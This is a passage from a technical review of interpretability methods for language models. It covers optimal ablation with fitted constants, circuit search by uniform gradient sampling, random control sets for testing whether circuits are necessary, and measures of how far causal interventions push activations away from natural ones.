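The researchers kept the constants realistic in two ways. An attention head in GPT-2 small computes a vector of 64 numbers, which a matrix then expands to the 768 entries of the residual stream. The researchers fitted the 64 numbers, so a constant can only write in directions that the head can write in. They also left activations unchanged at the padding token that begins every prompt. These activations are the same for every input, so they carry no information about it, and heads may attend to the padding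 token when no other token is relevant.

They first ablated the 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks of GPT-2 small one at a time on the Mary-and-John task. For counterfactual ablation, each donor prompt was the original prompt with its names replaced by three unrelated ones.

| Replacement | Average loss gap | Optimal gap as a share of this gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual gaps |
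|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over three-name prompts | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson argue that, for the median component, spoofing accounts for two thirds of the mean-ablation gap and almost nine tenths of the zero-ablation gap. They take the high rank correlation with counterfactual ablation as further support, because researchers choose matched donors to limit contradictions.

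But a rank correlation compares only the order of the components. For the median component, the optimal gap is 89 per cent of the counterfactual gap, but the average counterfactual gap is more than eight times the average optimal gap. A minority of components must therefore have far larger gaps with matched donors than with fitted constants. These may be heads that copy names, because a donor with three unrelated names can make such a head promote a wrong name.

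### Fitting constants for a whole set

For a circuit, Li and Janson fit one constant per component and use it for every ablated edge from that component. A separate constant for each edge would also be independent of the input, but it would require fitting more than two million numbers instead of about 19,000, because their graph of GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. They also suspect that separate constants might add to the network's computing capacity. With shared constants, ablating all of a component's outgoing edges is also the same as ablating the component.

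The constants have to be fitted jointly because the best value for one depends on the others. If two outputs always cancel, for example, replacing them with 3 and −3 works as well as replacing both with 0, but replacing them with 3 and 0 would add 3 to the total. A jointly fitted constant is therefore part of a combination that works for a particular ablated set, so it doesn't show what the component's default output is.

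This rules out the usual search for circuits, which removes one edge at a time and keeps each removal that barely raises the loss. Every trial removal would need newly fitted constants. Li and Janson used 10,000 batches per fit for finished circuits. At that rate, a single pass over the edges would take about 325 million batches.

### Uniform gradient sampling

Their solution was *uniform gradient sampling*, a search that adjusts the circuit and the constants in the same runs. Each edge has a coefficient α, and the component at its far end receives

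α × original output + (1 − α) × constant

An edge is in the circuit at α = 1 and ablated at α = 0. The search also keeps an estimate θ of the probability that each edge belongs in the best circuit. Training pushes these estimates towards 0 or 1.

To update θ, the search has to estimate how much the loss would change if the edge were removed. Measuring this directly would take two runs per edge. Calculus provides a shortcut:

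loss at α = 1 − loss at α = 0 = average slope of the loss as α goes from 0 to 1

If α is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the slope at α equals, on average, the quantity needed for the search. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the edges at once.

The shortcut is exact only if a single edge has an intermediate value. When many edges do, they disturb one another's estimates. The search therefore limits how often this happens:

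| Coefficient | Probability | For θ = 0.5 | For θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random value between 0 and 1 | θ(1 − θ) | 25% | 9% |
| 1 (keep the edge) | θ − θ(1 − θ)/2 | 37.5% | 85.5% |
| 0 (ablate the edge) | 1 − θ − θ(1 − θ)/2 | 37.5% | 5.5% |

As it becomes clearer whether an edge should be kept, the edge takes intermediate values less often and interferes less with other edges. A penalty for each retained edge keeps the circuit small, and an extra penalty discourages edges that would add a component the circuit hardly uses.

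Training updates the constants using only edges with α = 0 in that run. Including intermediate values would find the best constants for blending with the original output rather than replacing it. The final circuit consists of the edges with θ above 0.5. For the final evaluation, Li and Janson discarded the constants from the search and fitted new ones for each circuit, starting from the means.

The search also works with other replacement values, and it accounts for part of the paper's improvement by itself. With matched donors, it found a 385-edge circuit for the name task with a KL divergence of 0.220. The smallest circuit of similar quality from the one-edge-at-a-time method had about twice as many edges. A fair comparison of replacement values therefore has to use the same search for all of them.

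### Results for circuits

Li and Janson made that comparison on the name task. With circuits of 1,000 edges, about 3 per cent of the total, the loss gap under optimal ablation was 32 per cent lower than under counterfactual ablation, 62 per cent lower than under mean ablation and 88 per cent lower than under resample ablation. The differences were larger for smaller circuits. Optimal ablation also gave the lowest gaps on the task of choosing a later year. It did this with one constant for all token positions, while the other methods could use a different value at each.

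The 88 per cent figure reflects badly aligned donors more than resampling in general. The name task mixes several sentence templates, so a random donor often has a different kind of word at nearly every position, while the year task has only one template. In a separate test on smaller circuits, the gap under resampling was 1.78 for the name task, nearly seven times the gap under means (0.26). For the year task it was 0.056, less than twice the gap under means (0.033).

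The comparison with matched donors is better evidence of spoofing. A matched donor keeps some information about the input, while a constant keeps none. If the circuit still does better with constants, the donors must be causing damage beyond deleting information.

Li and Janson also evaluated the circuits that other researchers had found by hand for the two tasks. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had a gap 29 per cent lower than the hand-found circuit's on the name task and 42 per cent lower on the year task. Under the other three methods, search found circuits that were smaller than the hand-found ones, with gaps 84 to 85 per cent lower on the name task and 70 to 84 per cent lower on the year task. They interpret these results to mean that the hand-found circuits contain most of the important components, and that spoofing had made them look bad.

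This assumes that the people who found the circuits were mostly right. The same pattern could arise if fitted constants made up for whatever a circuit lacks, so that a mediocre circuit scored nearly as well as a good one. It could also arise if, under the other methods, the search partly selected edges that happen to counteract a particular replacement value, since the hand-found circuits were not chosen by that search.

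### Other uses of fitted constants

In *optimal constant attention*, Li and Janson ablated much larger parts of a network. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, they replaced the output of every attention layer after a chosen point with jointly fitted constants at the last token position. That position then received nothing more from earlier words, although its MLP blocks still ran. When the replacement began at about layer 35, the loss against the full model's predictions was below 0.01. Constants can therefore replace roughly the last quarter of the attention layers at that position with almost no damage on average, so a large joint ablation isn't always destructive.

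They also changed *causal tracing*, a method for locating where a model retrieves facts. Researchers erase the subject of a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restore the original output of a few layers, and measure how much of the lost probability of "Paris" returns. The original method erases the subject with random noise. When they used a fitted constant instead, the peak recovery from restoring five consecutive attention layers at the last position rose from 20.2 to 42.6 per cent. The average recovery for five-layer windows centred on layers 15 to 23 fell from 7.0 to 1.7 per cent.

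The contrast is sharper, but the peak is not directly comparable because Li and Janson fitted each constant to minimise the loss *after* the restoration, which favours high recovery. The low values for the middle layers are more convincing because they fell despite this bias.

### Whether all the excess is spoofing

Li and Janson attribute the entire difference between the optimal gap and the gap under any other total ablation to spoofing. This follows from their definitions and the proof, but it gives "spoofing" a very wide meaning. A constant can't carry information about the current input, but it can carry information about the task. In the yes-or-no example, the best constant reflects the fact that three quarters of the answers are "yes". In the name task, constants can make names in general more likely. Zeros don't provide this default. Any loss from its absence counts as spoofing, although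 it would be just as natural to say the ablation removed something the component contributed.

Whether the default should count depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. If the ablation partly defines the task, as Miller and colleagues argue, then under optimal ablation the circuit only has to supply what the best constants can't. Optimal ablation then suits a claim about how the model chooses between names, but not a claim about why it predicts a name at all.

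A fitted constant may also activate a mechanism that the model doesn't normally use. Li and Janson mention this risk but think that a model is unlikely to have many dormant mechanisms for a complex task, since they would waste capacity. Yet on the task used here, the backup heads in GPT-2 small become much more active when the name movers are removed. In the hypothetical dropout model described earlier, module M3 takes over when M2's output is zero. The best constant for M2 would then be zero, and its optimal gap would be small, which correctly reflects how well the model can do without M2 but not how much it normally relies on M2.

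Normalisation gives the constants another way to lower the loss. A large constant in a direction that later layers don't use would increase the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation would scale down every retained contribution and make the predictions less confident. Constants that partly cancel the stream could make the predictions more confident. The fit could therefore correct a circuit whose predictions are generally over- or underconfident without restoring anything the ablated components did. Refitting the constants with the normalisation frozen would show how much of the improvement comes from this effect.

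Researchers could avoid fitting replacement values by training networks to treat zero as a missing component, which is roughly what dropout does. Li and Janson object that the results would describe a different network from the one being studied. Dropout also encourages a network to repeat the same computation in many places, which makes it harder to tell what each component does.

### Whether constants can do the task themselves

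Fitting the constants adjusts about 19,000 numbers, which might teach the model the task, as fine-tuning would. To check this, Li and Janson fitted constants around random circuits. On the name task, random circuits of 400 to 500 edges had an average gap of 2.72, compared with 0.18 for a circuit found by search. On the year task, with 200 to 300 edges, the gaps were 0.90 and 0.029. Fitting constants therefore can't produce the behaviour from arbitrary components.

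The fitted constants reduced the random circuits' gap on the name task by 40 per cent, from 4.53 under mean ablation. A fitted default may explain much of that reduction. But the constants reduced the searched circuit's gap by a similar proportion, so the random circuits' gap was still 15 times as large, compared with 17 times under mean ablation. This is some evidence against fitted constants making all circuits look alike, although a random circuit is much easier to tell apart than one that is nearly right.

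For this test, Li and Janson stopped training after 200 batches to save time. A smaller check suggested that training longer would hardly help the random circuits.

### Right answers and the model's own mistakes

A circuit can match a model closely on average and still fail to reproduce its mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* by separating the prompts that the full model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. On the wrong ones, a circuit matched only if it gave the same wrong answer. They used two tasks. In the name task, GPT-2 small chose the wrong one of the two names on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. In the other, a four-layer model had to name the next argument in Python documentation, and it was wrong on 35 per cent of prompts.

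Each cell below gives the percentage of matching answers, first on prompts the model answered correctly and then on prompts it got wrong.

| Circuit | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names, 26 heads found by hand | 99.5 / 15.2 | 91.2 / 40.6 | 100.0 / 10.0 |
| Names, 402 edges | 97.3 / 11.8 | 91.5 / 24.8 | 99.7 / 8.1 |
| Names, 6,498 edges | 99.1 / 41.7 | 97.8 / 51.4 | 99.8 / 44.0 |
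| Names, about 260 edges | 98.3 / 11.4 | 93.7 / 17.6 | 99.2 / 15.2 |
| Python, 8 heads found by hand | 77.1 / 35.8 | 47.2 / 38.9 | 81.6 / 42.5 |
| Python, 129 edges | 67.7 / 53.3 | 71.7 / 56.3 | 83.4 / 41.5 |
| Python, 52 edges | 74.8 / 37.2 | 59.0 / 42.0 | 78.9 / 39.1 |
| Python, 500 edges | 65.6 / 69.4 | 66.3 / 66.3 | 89.9 / 60.0 |

Optimal ablation gave the best match for all eight circuits on prompts the model answered correctly. On prompts the model got wrong, it gave the worst match for four circuits and the best for only one. With fitted constants, the name circuit found by hand chose the right name on every sampled prompt that the model got right, but also on 90 per cent of the prompts that the model got wrong.

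The full model tends to have only a slight preference when it is wrong, so a small disturbance could reverse its choice. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a prompt the model answered correctly, but with about as slight a preference. The hand-found circuit with fitted constants still matched 98.4 per cent of the correct answers in these pairs and only 10.2 per cent of the mistakes, so slight preferences don't explain the difference.

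In the name task, constants can't supply the right answer directly, because it changes from prompt to prompt. Fitting them also didn't reward correcting the model's mistakes, since Zhang and colleagues used the full model's predictions as the target, including the wrong ones. But the fit minimises an average loss, and the model is wrong on fewer than 1 per cent of prompts. Constants that help the circuit find the right name more reliably will lower that average even if the circuit then reproduces fewer of the model's mistakes.

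Most of the missing errors have another cause, however, since mean ablation involves no fitting and missed nearly as many. Zhang and colleagues restored 63 pairs of a head and a token position to the hand-found circuit, still using means for everything else. The circuit then reproduced 75.1 per cent of the mistakes in a new test set, up from 14.2 per cent, while its match on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Many of the mistakes depended on information from omitted heads, for example about the object being given. Every total ablation deletes that information, so the low score here correctly reflects what the circuit lacks.

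The higher match on mistakes under resampling is less impressive than it looks, because with only two names to choose from, random guessing would reproduce half the mistakes. Resampling also made the hand-found circuit wrong on nearly 9 per cent of the prompts that the model gets right, which suggests that some of the mistakes it shares with the model were accidental.

Ablation itself can also remove mistakes, apart from any effect of the constants. Li and Janson ablated late attention layers in GPT-2 XL and gave it classification prompts that included wrongly labelled examples. When sorting Wikipedia articles by topic, the ablated model was 28.8 percentage points more accurate than the full one at the best cut-off layer. A proposed explanation is that early layers compute the right label, and later attention layers then bring in the false labels from the examples.

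### The cost of refitting, and other replacement values

Constants have to be fitted separately for each set of ablated components, while the same means can be used for every circuit. For each circuit in the name task, Zhang and colleagues went through 13,000 prompts 12 or 13 times. Thirteen passes take about 170,000 runs with gradients. They used a second set of prompts to decide when to stop and a third to measure the results. The near-perfect match on correct answers shows that the constants transferred to unseen prompts. Those prompts came from the same templates, though, so the result doesn't establish that the constants would work with different wording.

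An incomplete fit can also change the result of a comparison. In the full-length experiments, optimal ablation gave the lowest gaps for the year task. After the shortened training of 200 batches, however, Li and Janson's circuit for this task had a gap of 0.029 with fitted constants and 0.021 with matched donors. Gradient descent may also stop at a local optimum. The measured gap is therefore an upper estimate of the true optimal gap, and two circuits are comparable only if the fit worked equally well for both.

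In the MIB benchmark, fitted constants were no better than means for finding circuits for the name task, and much worse than the benchmark's own donors. The benchmark also evaluated every circuit with those donors, so it tested whether a circuit chosen with constants in place of the missing components still works with donor activations there instead. It didn't test how well optimal ablation measures the damage to a given circuit. A constant can replace a component that supplies only a fixed default, but the circuit may still need that component if the donor doesn't supply the same default.

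## Comparing with random sets of the same size

Fitting constants takes thousands of runs for each ablated set. To correct with less compute, researchers can keep zeros or means as the replacement values and also ablate a *control set*, a random set with the same number of components of each type. Any ablation of that size disturbs the network somewhat, so they count only the damage beyond what the control set causes. This works if the two sets cause the same amount of incidental damage, but matching the number and type of components doesn't guarantee that.

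### The necessity score

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani use control sets to test circuits for six tasks in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic, the name task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of science exam questions.

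For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block by its estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit is the set of components kept for at least half of the examples. They then set the whole circuit to zero and measured accuracy on new examples. The control set has the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit, drawn at random from outside it.

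necessity = (accuracy with control set ablated − accuracy with circuit ablated) / accuracy of full model

Suppose the full model answers 80 per cent of questions correctly, and accuracy is 60 per cent without the random set and 20 per cent without the circuit. The circuit's raw effect is 60 points, but its necessity is (60 − 20)/80, or 0.5. The necessity score is negative if removing the random set lowers accuracy more than removing the circuit.

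Li and Subramani found an average necessity of 0.56 when they scored components with EAP-IG, a method that estimates effects from gradients. The average was 0.11 with RelP, which uses different rules to trace importance back through the network.

Necessity also varies with the task and the size of the circuit. The May 2026 version of the paper reports necessity for five circuit sizes, with a stricter rule that a component must be on the list for 97 per cent of examples. The columns below show the share of components kept for each example.

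| Model and task | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, addition | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ARC Easy | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, names | 0.02 | −0.16 | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B, addition | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC Easy | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-4B, names | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.05 |

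Scores for different tasks aren't directly comparable. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right a quarter of the time, so if its normal accuracy is 80 per cent, necessity can hardly exceed (80 − 25)/80, or 0.69. Addition has no such floor. On Boolean logic, which has two possible answers, Gemma-2-2B is right 51 per cent of the time. It has almost no accuracy above chance to lose, so a necessity near zero isn't evidence about the circuit.

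Gemma-2-2B also had a necessity near zero on the name task, but for a different reason. Li and Subramani repeated the test with features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express the residual stream as a few active features out of many thousands. Ablating the 256 features that ranked among the top features for at least half of the name prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent. Ablating each prompt's own top features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, reducing its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. The features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt, so a circuit built from shared features leaves them out.

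### Another task's circuit as the control

A component can be essential to a task simply because the model needs it for everything. To test for this, Li and Subramani also measured each task's accuracy after ablating the other five tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = drop from ablating the task's own circuit − average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits

For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, ablating another task's circuit lowered accuracy on a task nearly as much as ablating the task's own circuit. The average gap was 0.7 points with EAP-IG and 5.4 with RelP. In the May version, ablating Llama-3.2-3B's addition circuit lowered its accuracy at addition by 99 points, and ablating other tasks' circuits lowered it by the same amount on average. Circuits of individual MLP neurons were far more task-specific, with gaps of 29.4 points for EAP-IG and 26.8 for RelP.

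The coarse circuits are unspecific because they share most of their components. Li and Subramani measure overlap as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two random sets that each contain 10 per cent of a model's components would share about 1 per cent of the model's components and together cover 19 per cent, so their overlap would be about 5 per cent. In the Gemma models, the EAP-IG circuits for any two tasks overlapped by 62 to 100 per cent. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 19 per cent, except for the two ARC tasks.

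Some of this overlap is unavoidable. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads but only 26 MLP blocks, and EAP-IG ranks most of the blocks above nearly all the heads. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22, so if they contain nothing else, they overlap by at least 85 per cent.

A circuit can also have task-specific parts when the gap is near zero. In the May version, Li and Subramani ablated only the components in one task's circuit and not in another's. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing the components specific to addition lowered accuracy by about 83 points on addition and about 18 on other tasks. Comparing whole circuits didn't show this difference because every task's circuit contained enough shared components that ablating it destroyed performance on addition.

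### Zeros compared with means

An appendix repeats the measurements with mean ablation.

| Circuit and scoring method | Necessity, zeros | Necessity, means | Specificity gap, zeros | Specificity gap, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

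The main conclusions do not change: coarse circuits are unspecific, neuron circuits are much more specific, and the two scoring methods give different results for how necessary the coarse circuits are. Necessity changed most for the RelP neuron circuits of the two Llama models, falling from 0.48 to 0.39 in one and from 0.49 to 0.36 in the other.

This is a fairly weak check on off-distribution damage, at least for the Llama models. The earlier study of grammatical agreement found mean activations very close to zero in Llama models, so replacing outputs with zero may be nearly the same as replacing them with the mean. Resampling would be a more demanding test because it keeps the outputs' usual variation.

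### Whether the control set is comparable

The paper's component counts imply that the circuit contains more than half of the model's MLP blocks in all thirty combinations of model and task, so a control set drawn from outside the circuit can't contain as many. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains all 28 MLP blocks, which leaves none for the control set. The paper doesn't explain how Li and Subramani filled the control sets when too few blocks remained. If they used fewer blocks, or heads instead, the necessity of 0.56 partly reflects the difference between losing most of the MLP blocks and losing mainly heads.

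RelP circuits contain fewer MLP blocks, and an exact match was possible for about half of the combinations. Their necessity scores are much lower, as expected if poor matching had inflated the EAP-IG score. But the two methods also select different components, so the lower scores don't prove that poor matching was the cause.

Even a perfect match in number and type doesn't equalise displacement. In its basic form, the gradient method scores a component as

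score = (activation on donor input − activation on original input) · gradient

If two components have the same gradient but one changes twice as much between the inputs, that one scores twice as high. High-scoring components may therefore tend to write larger vectors. Doubling every output in a set quadruples the expected squared displacement under zero ablation, so ablating the circuit could do more damage than ablating the control set just because it moves the stream further. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the scoring may favour large activations, but argue that a positive necessity score shows the components matter. Larger displacement could also raise that score, however.

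Few studies report the norms (lengths) needed to check this. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) built an agent for a simulated robot task around one frozen layer of Gemma 4 31B, a Google language model. Zeroing one attention head lowered the success rate from 63.3 to 10.0 per cent, while zeroing another in the same layer lowered it to 46.7 per cent, so the first head's effect was 3.2 times as large. The first head's effect was also 2.8 times that of heads with a similar activation norm, but only 1.2 times that of a head whose output matrix had a similar norm.

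These ratios are imprecise because each success rate comes from only 30 attempts, and the first control head's effect amounts to five extra failures. The tested head still ranked fourth out of 32 after a regression removed the influence of the output matrix's norm, so the norm probably doesn't explain its whole effect. Still, the choice of control determined whether the tested head looked exceptional or ordinary. Matching sets on measured displacement would be more direct, and the next section covers how to measure it.

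The comparison also fails when both ablations destroy the model's performance. On ARC Easy, the necessity score of Qwen3-4B's circuit falls from 0.54 to 0.00, then rises to 0.64 as the circuit grows. The middle score is zero because ablating the control set did as much damage as ablating the circuit, which lowered accuracy by about 75 points. The next control set was larger but left most of the accuracy intact. A score based on a single random set can therefore depend heavily on which components are in it.

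The comparison is more informative when the model still works without the random edges. When Senthil Kumar cut every edge in the condensed circuits for the name task, median accuracy across eight models and three training runs was 0.52. Cutting the same number of random edges left it at 0.98, so the number of cuts alone can't explain the lower accuracy.

A finer measure than accuracy also helps when accuracy is already close to its minimum. Huang (2026) points out in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that GPT-2 small gets every answer wrong on a simple addition task, so no ablation can lower its accuracy. An ablation can still lower the log-probability of the right answer.

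### Many random circuits instead of one

With many control sets, a researcher can see how unusual the circuit's effect is. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used 100 random circuits as a reference distribution. They built each one by adding random paths between the model's input and output until it had the required number of edges. They tested six circuits, including the name circuit and the later-year circuit in GPT-2 small.

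The sufficiency test checks whether a circuit matches the full model better than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. To pass at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the circuit must beat at least 96 of the 100 random circuits. The name and later-year circuits passed even against random circuits with 90 per cent of the model's edges.

Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits for the copying task with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit beat all 100. Beating random circuits is easy, however, because even a large one usually lacks something the task needs. If a random circuit had an independent 90 per cent chance of including each edge, it would contain all 50 edges of a small circuit only 0.5 per cent of the time.

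To test whether a circuit was necessary, Shi and colleagues compared the damage from ablating it with the damage from ablating random circuits of the same size. Ablating each of the four circuits found in trained models did significantly more damage than ablating random circuits drawn from the rest of the model. When the random circuits were drawn from the whole model, and so could include some of the tested circuit's edges, the circuit for completing Python documentation failed the test. Li and Subramani drew their control sets from outside the circuit, which makes the test easier to pass.

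Shi and colleagues then enlarged the random circuits until they covered the whole model. With matched donors, ablating the whole model did *less* damage than ablating only the name circuit or only the later-year circuit. This didn't happen when they ablated with zeros.

One likely reason is that the fully ablated model is processing the donor prompt. In the name task, that prompt contains neither of the original names, so the model should have little preference between them. If the original logit difference is 3.5, full ablation would shift it by about 3.5, to near 0. Ablating only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts, and if the model then prefers the wrong name by 1, the shift is 4.5. So when the replacement activations come from a donor prompt, ablating a larger set doesn't necessarily make a harsher control.

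Shi and colleagues also used random edges to look for unnecessary parts of a circuit. They added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new edges, and recorded how much the output changed. They repeated this thousands of times to measure how much removing a presumably useless edge changes the output. By this standard, the name and later-year circuits both contained unnecessary edges. Removing about 20 per cent of the edges from the name circuit and 50 per cent from the later-year circuit hardly changed how well they matched the model.

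A set of components can have a larger effect than random sets without being specific to its task. Huang zeroed each head of GPT-2 small separately on a copying task and selected the five with the largest effects. On new prompts, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 on average. The average was 0.029 for 1,000 random sets of five and 0.051 for 1,000 sets from the same layers. None of the 2,000 sets reached 0.412.

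But the selected heads also mattered for addition. Their effect on copying exceeded their effect on addition by 0.139, and about 8 per cent of random sets showed a difference at least that large. In a repeat with more prompts, the difference shrank to 0.056, and about 27 per cent of random sets equalled or exceeded it. Huang averaged single-head effects, so the 1,000 control sets needed no extra runs. Joint ablation requires a separate run for each control set, because the joint effect may differ from the sum of the single-ablation effects.

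Random sets are also at a disadvantage because they weren't selected for doing well. A search over many subsets can find one that beats them by chance, which is why Huang measured the effects on new prompts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes running the same search on networks with randomised weights and using those results as the reference distribution. If the search finds equally good circuits there, a high score on the trained network is no evidence of a learned mechanism. This comparison controls for the search but doesn't correct for off-distribution damage, because a randomised network may respond to ablation quite differently from a trained one.

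## Measuring how far an intervention moves the activations

A researcher can find the length of a displacement by subtracting one activation from another, but can't tell from length alone whether an intervention has taken the network off-distribution, as the circle example showed. Two recent studies measure more than length. One compares whole collections of altered and natural activations, and the other changes the size of an intervention step by step and records how the rest of the network responds.

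### Comparing altered with natural activations

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) uses the *earth mover's distance*, the smallest average distance that the points in one collection have to travel to form the other. Suppose a component outputs −1 on half of all inputs and 1 on the rest. Mean ablation moves every output by 1 to reach zero, and the earth mover's distance is also 1. Replacing each output with the opposite one moves every output by 2, but the earth mover's distance is zero because half the outputs are still −1 and half are still 1.

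The distance also detects unnatural combinations if researchers compute it on whole activation vectors. Suppose two components always have equal outputs, (−1, −1) or (1, 1). Resampling them from separate donors produces (−1, 1) or (1, −1) half the time. Each component still has its usual distribution, but the distance between the distributions of original and resampled pairs is 1.

Two finite samples of natural activations never match exactly, so the distance is above zero even without an intervention. As a baseline, Grant and colleagues therefore measure the distance between two sets of natural activations, one of which consists of the activations that the intervention is supposed to imitate. They tested three common interventions on the residual stream:

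- *Mean-difference patching* adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- A *sparse autoencoder* replaces an activation with its own reconstruction of it.
- *Distributed alignment search* learns new coordinates for the activations, in which one block of coordinates represents one variable, and swaps that block between two inputs.

The distance exceeded the baseline for all three methods, including mean-difference patching, which moves activations along a single direction and often changes the model's answers exactly as intended. An intervention can therefore succeed without producing natural activations. Grant and colleagues stress that this result doesn't invalidate the methods.

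### Why swapping natural values isn't enough

Grant and colleagues prove that swapping parts of natural activations can't, in general, avoid off-distribution activations. But researchers often treat resampling as a way to avoid them, and Makou and colleagues, for example, describe it that way.

Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are natural, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc at 1.41 from the centre. Such combinations always stay inside a set only if the set contains every combination of the values its coordinates can take. If the set is also convex (without dents or holes), it is a box aligned with the axes.

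This is because any combination of natural values can be built one swap at a time. Each value in the combination occurs in some natural activation. We can start with a natural activation that has the first value and swap in the others one at a time. If every swap gives a natural activation, the final activation, which has the whole combination, is natural too.

The possible excess grows with the number of donors. In a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1, taking each coordinate from a different donor can produce a point 10 units from the centre. That is the worst case, and the theorem does not establish how often typical swaps leave the natural set.

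### Harmless and harmful displacement

An unnatural activation does no harm if nothing downstream responds to the difference. If the next layer uses only the sum of two numbers, changing them from (3, 1) to (10, −6) has no effect on it. Grant and colleagues generalise this to any later computation ψ. A change v is in the *behavioural null-space* of ψ, for a set of activations X, if

ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

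One formal example has two variables, a and b, that rise and fall together. The rest of the network uses only the sign of b. Taking b from an input where both are low and putting it into a run where both are high creates a combination that never occurs naturally. But if b is positive on both inputs, the output stays the same. The displacement is harmless if the researcher only wants to know which variables affect the output.

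A shift in the activations that leaves the final output unchanged may still harm a claim about the steps inside ψ, because those steps can change. Circuit researchers make many such claims. Grant and colleagues therefore define harm relative to a claim, and they have no general method for identifying it.

Their example of harmful displacement is a tiny network that tells class A from class B. It reads four numbers, p, q, r and s, and has three neurons, each of which outputs zero if its formula gives a negative result:

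- neuron 1: 0.75p + 0.25q + 0.5s − 0.5
- neuron 2: q − 0.5
- neuron 3: p + q − r − s

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. Mean-difference patching takes A's average activation minus B's, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adds it to each B activation.

| Activation | p, q, r, s | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Score |
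|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, case 2 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, patched | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A's average | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The patch changes the answer to A in both cases, but this does not confirm that it inserted the network's signal for A. In case 1, the answer comes entirely from neuron 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Grant and colleagues call this a *hidden pathway*.

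They suggest moving a patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural A activations. In this example, doing so removes the effect, which they take as confirmation that the hidden pathway produced it. But the nearest weighted average here is A's own average, and the last row of the table shows that the network doesn't classify that as A either. An average of natural activations can be as unnatural as the centre of the circle in the earlier example, so the network's failure to classify the corrected activation as A is weak evidence about the original patch.

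A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, and a context signal that favours it. With the first B activation, this signal must exceed 1.25 before the network answers C. After the patch, 0.75 is enough. A researcher who tests the patch only with weak signals would miss this change.

One proposed check applies when any change in output counts as harm. A researcher finds natural activations close to the altered one, fits a flat surface through them, and isolates the part of the altered activation that lies off the surface. The researcher then adds this part to other natural activations to see whether the network responds to it. The check can miss effects that appear only in untested contexts.

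### Training an intervention to stay close

Grant and colleagues also tried to reduce the distance by changing how distributed alignment search learns its coordinates, while keeping the network's weights fixed. For each swap, they average natural activations that have the variable values the swap should produce, and use the average as a target. An extra term in the training loss adds a penalty when the altered activation is far from the target or points in a different direction.

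In a 7-billion-parameter language model, giving this term a small weight reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the intervention's accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, training on this term alone reduced the distance along the two relevant dimensions from 0.032 to 0.007, and accuracy was 99.9 per cent, compared with 99.7 per cent with the usual loss.

Grant and colleagues then trained coordinates on one group of classes and tested them on another. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the new classes fell by about 3.4 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance, and differences in distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Distance can therefore predict which interventions will transfer, at least in a simple task. They acknowledge that reducing the distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

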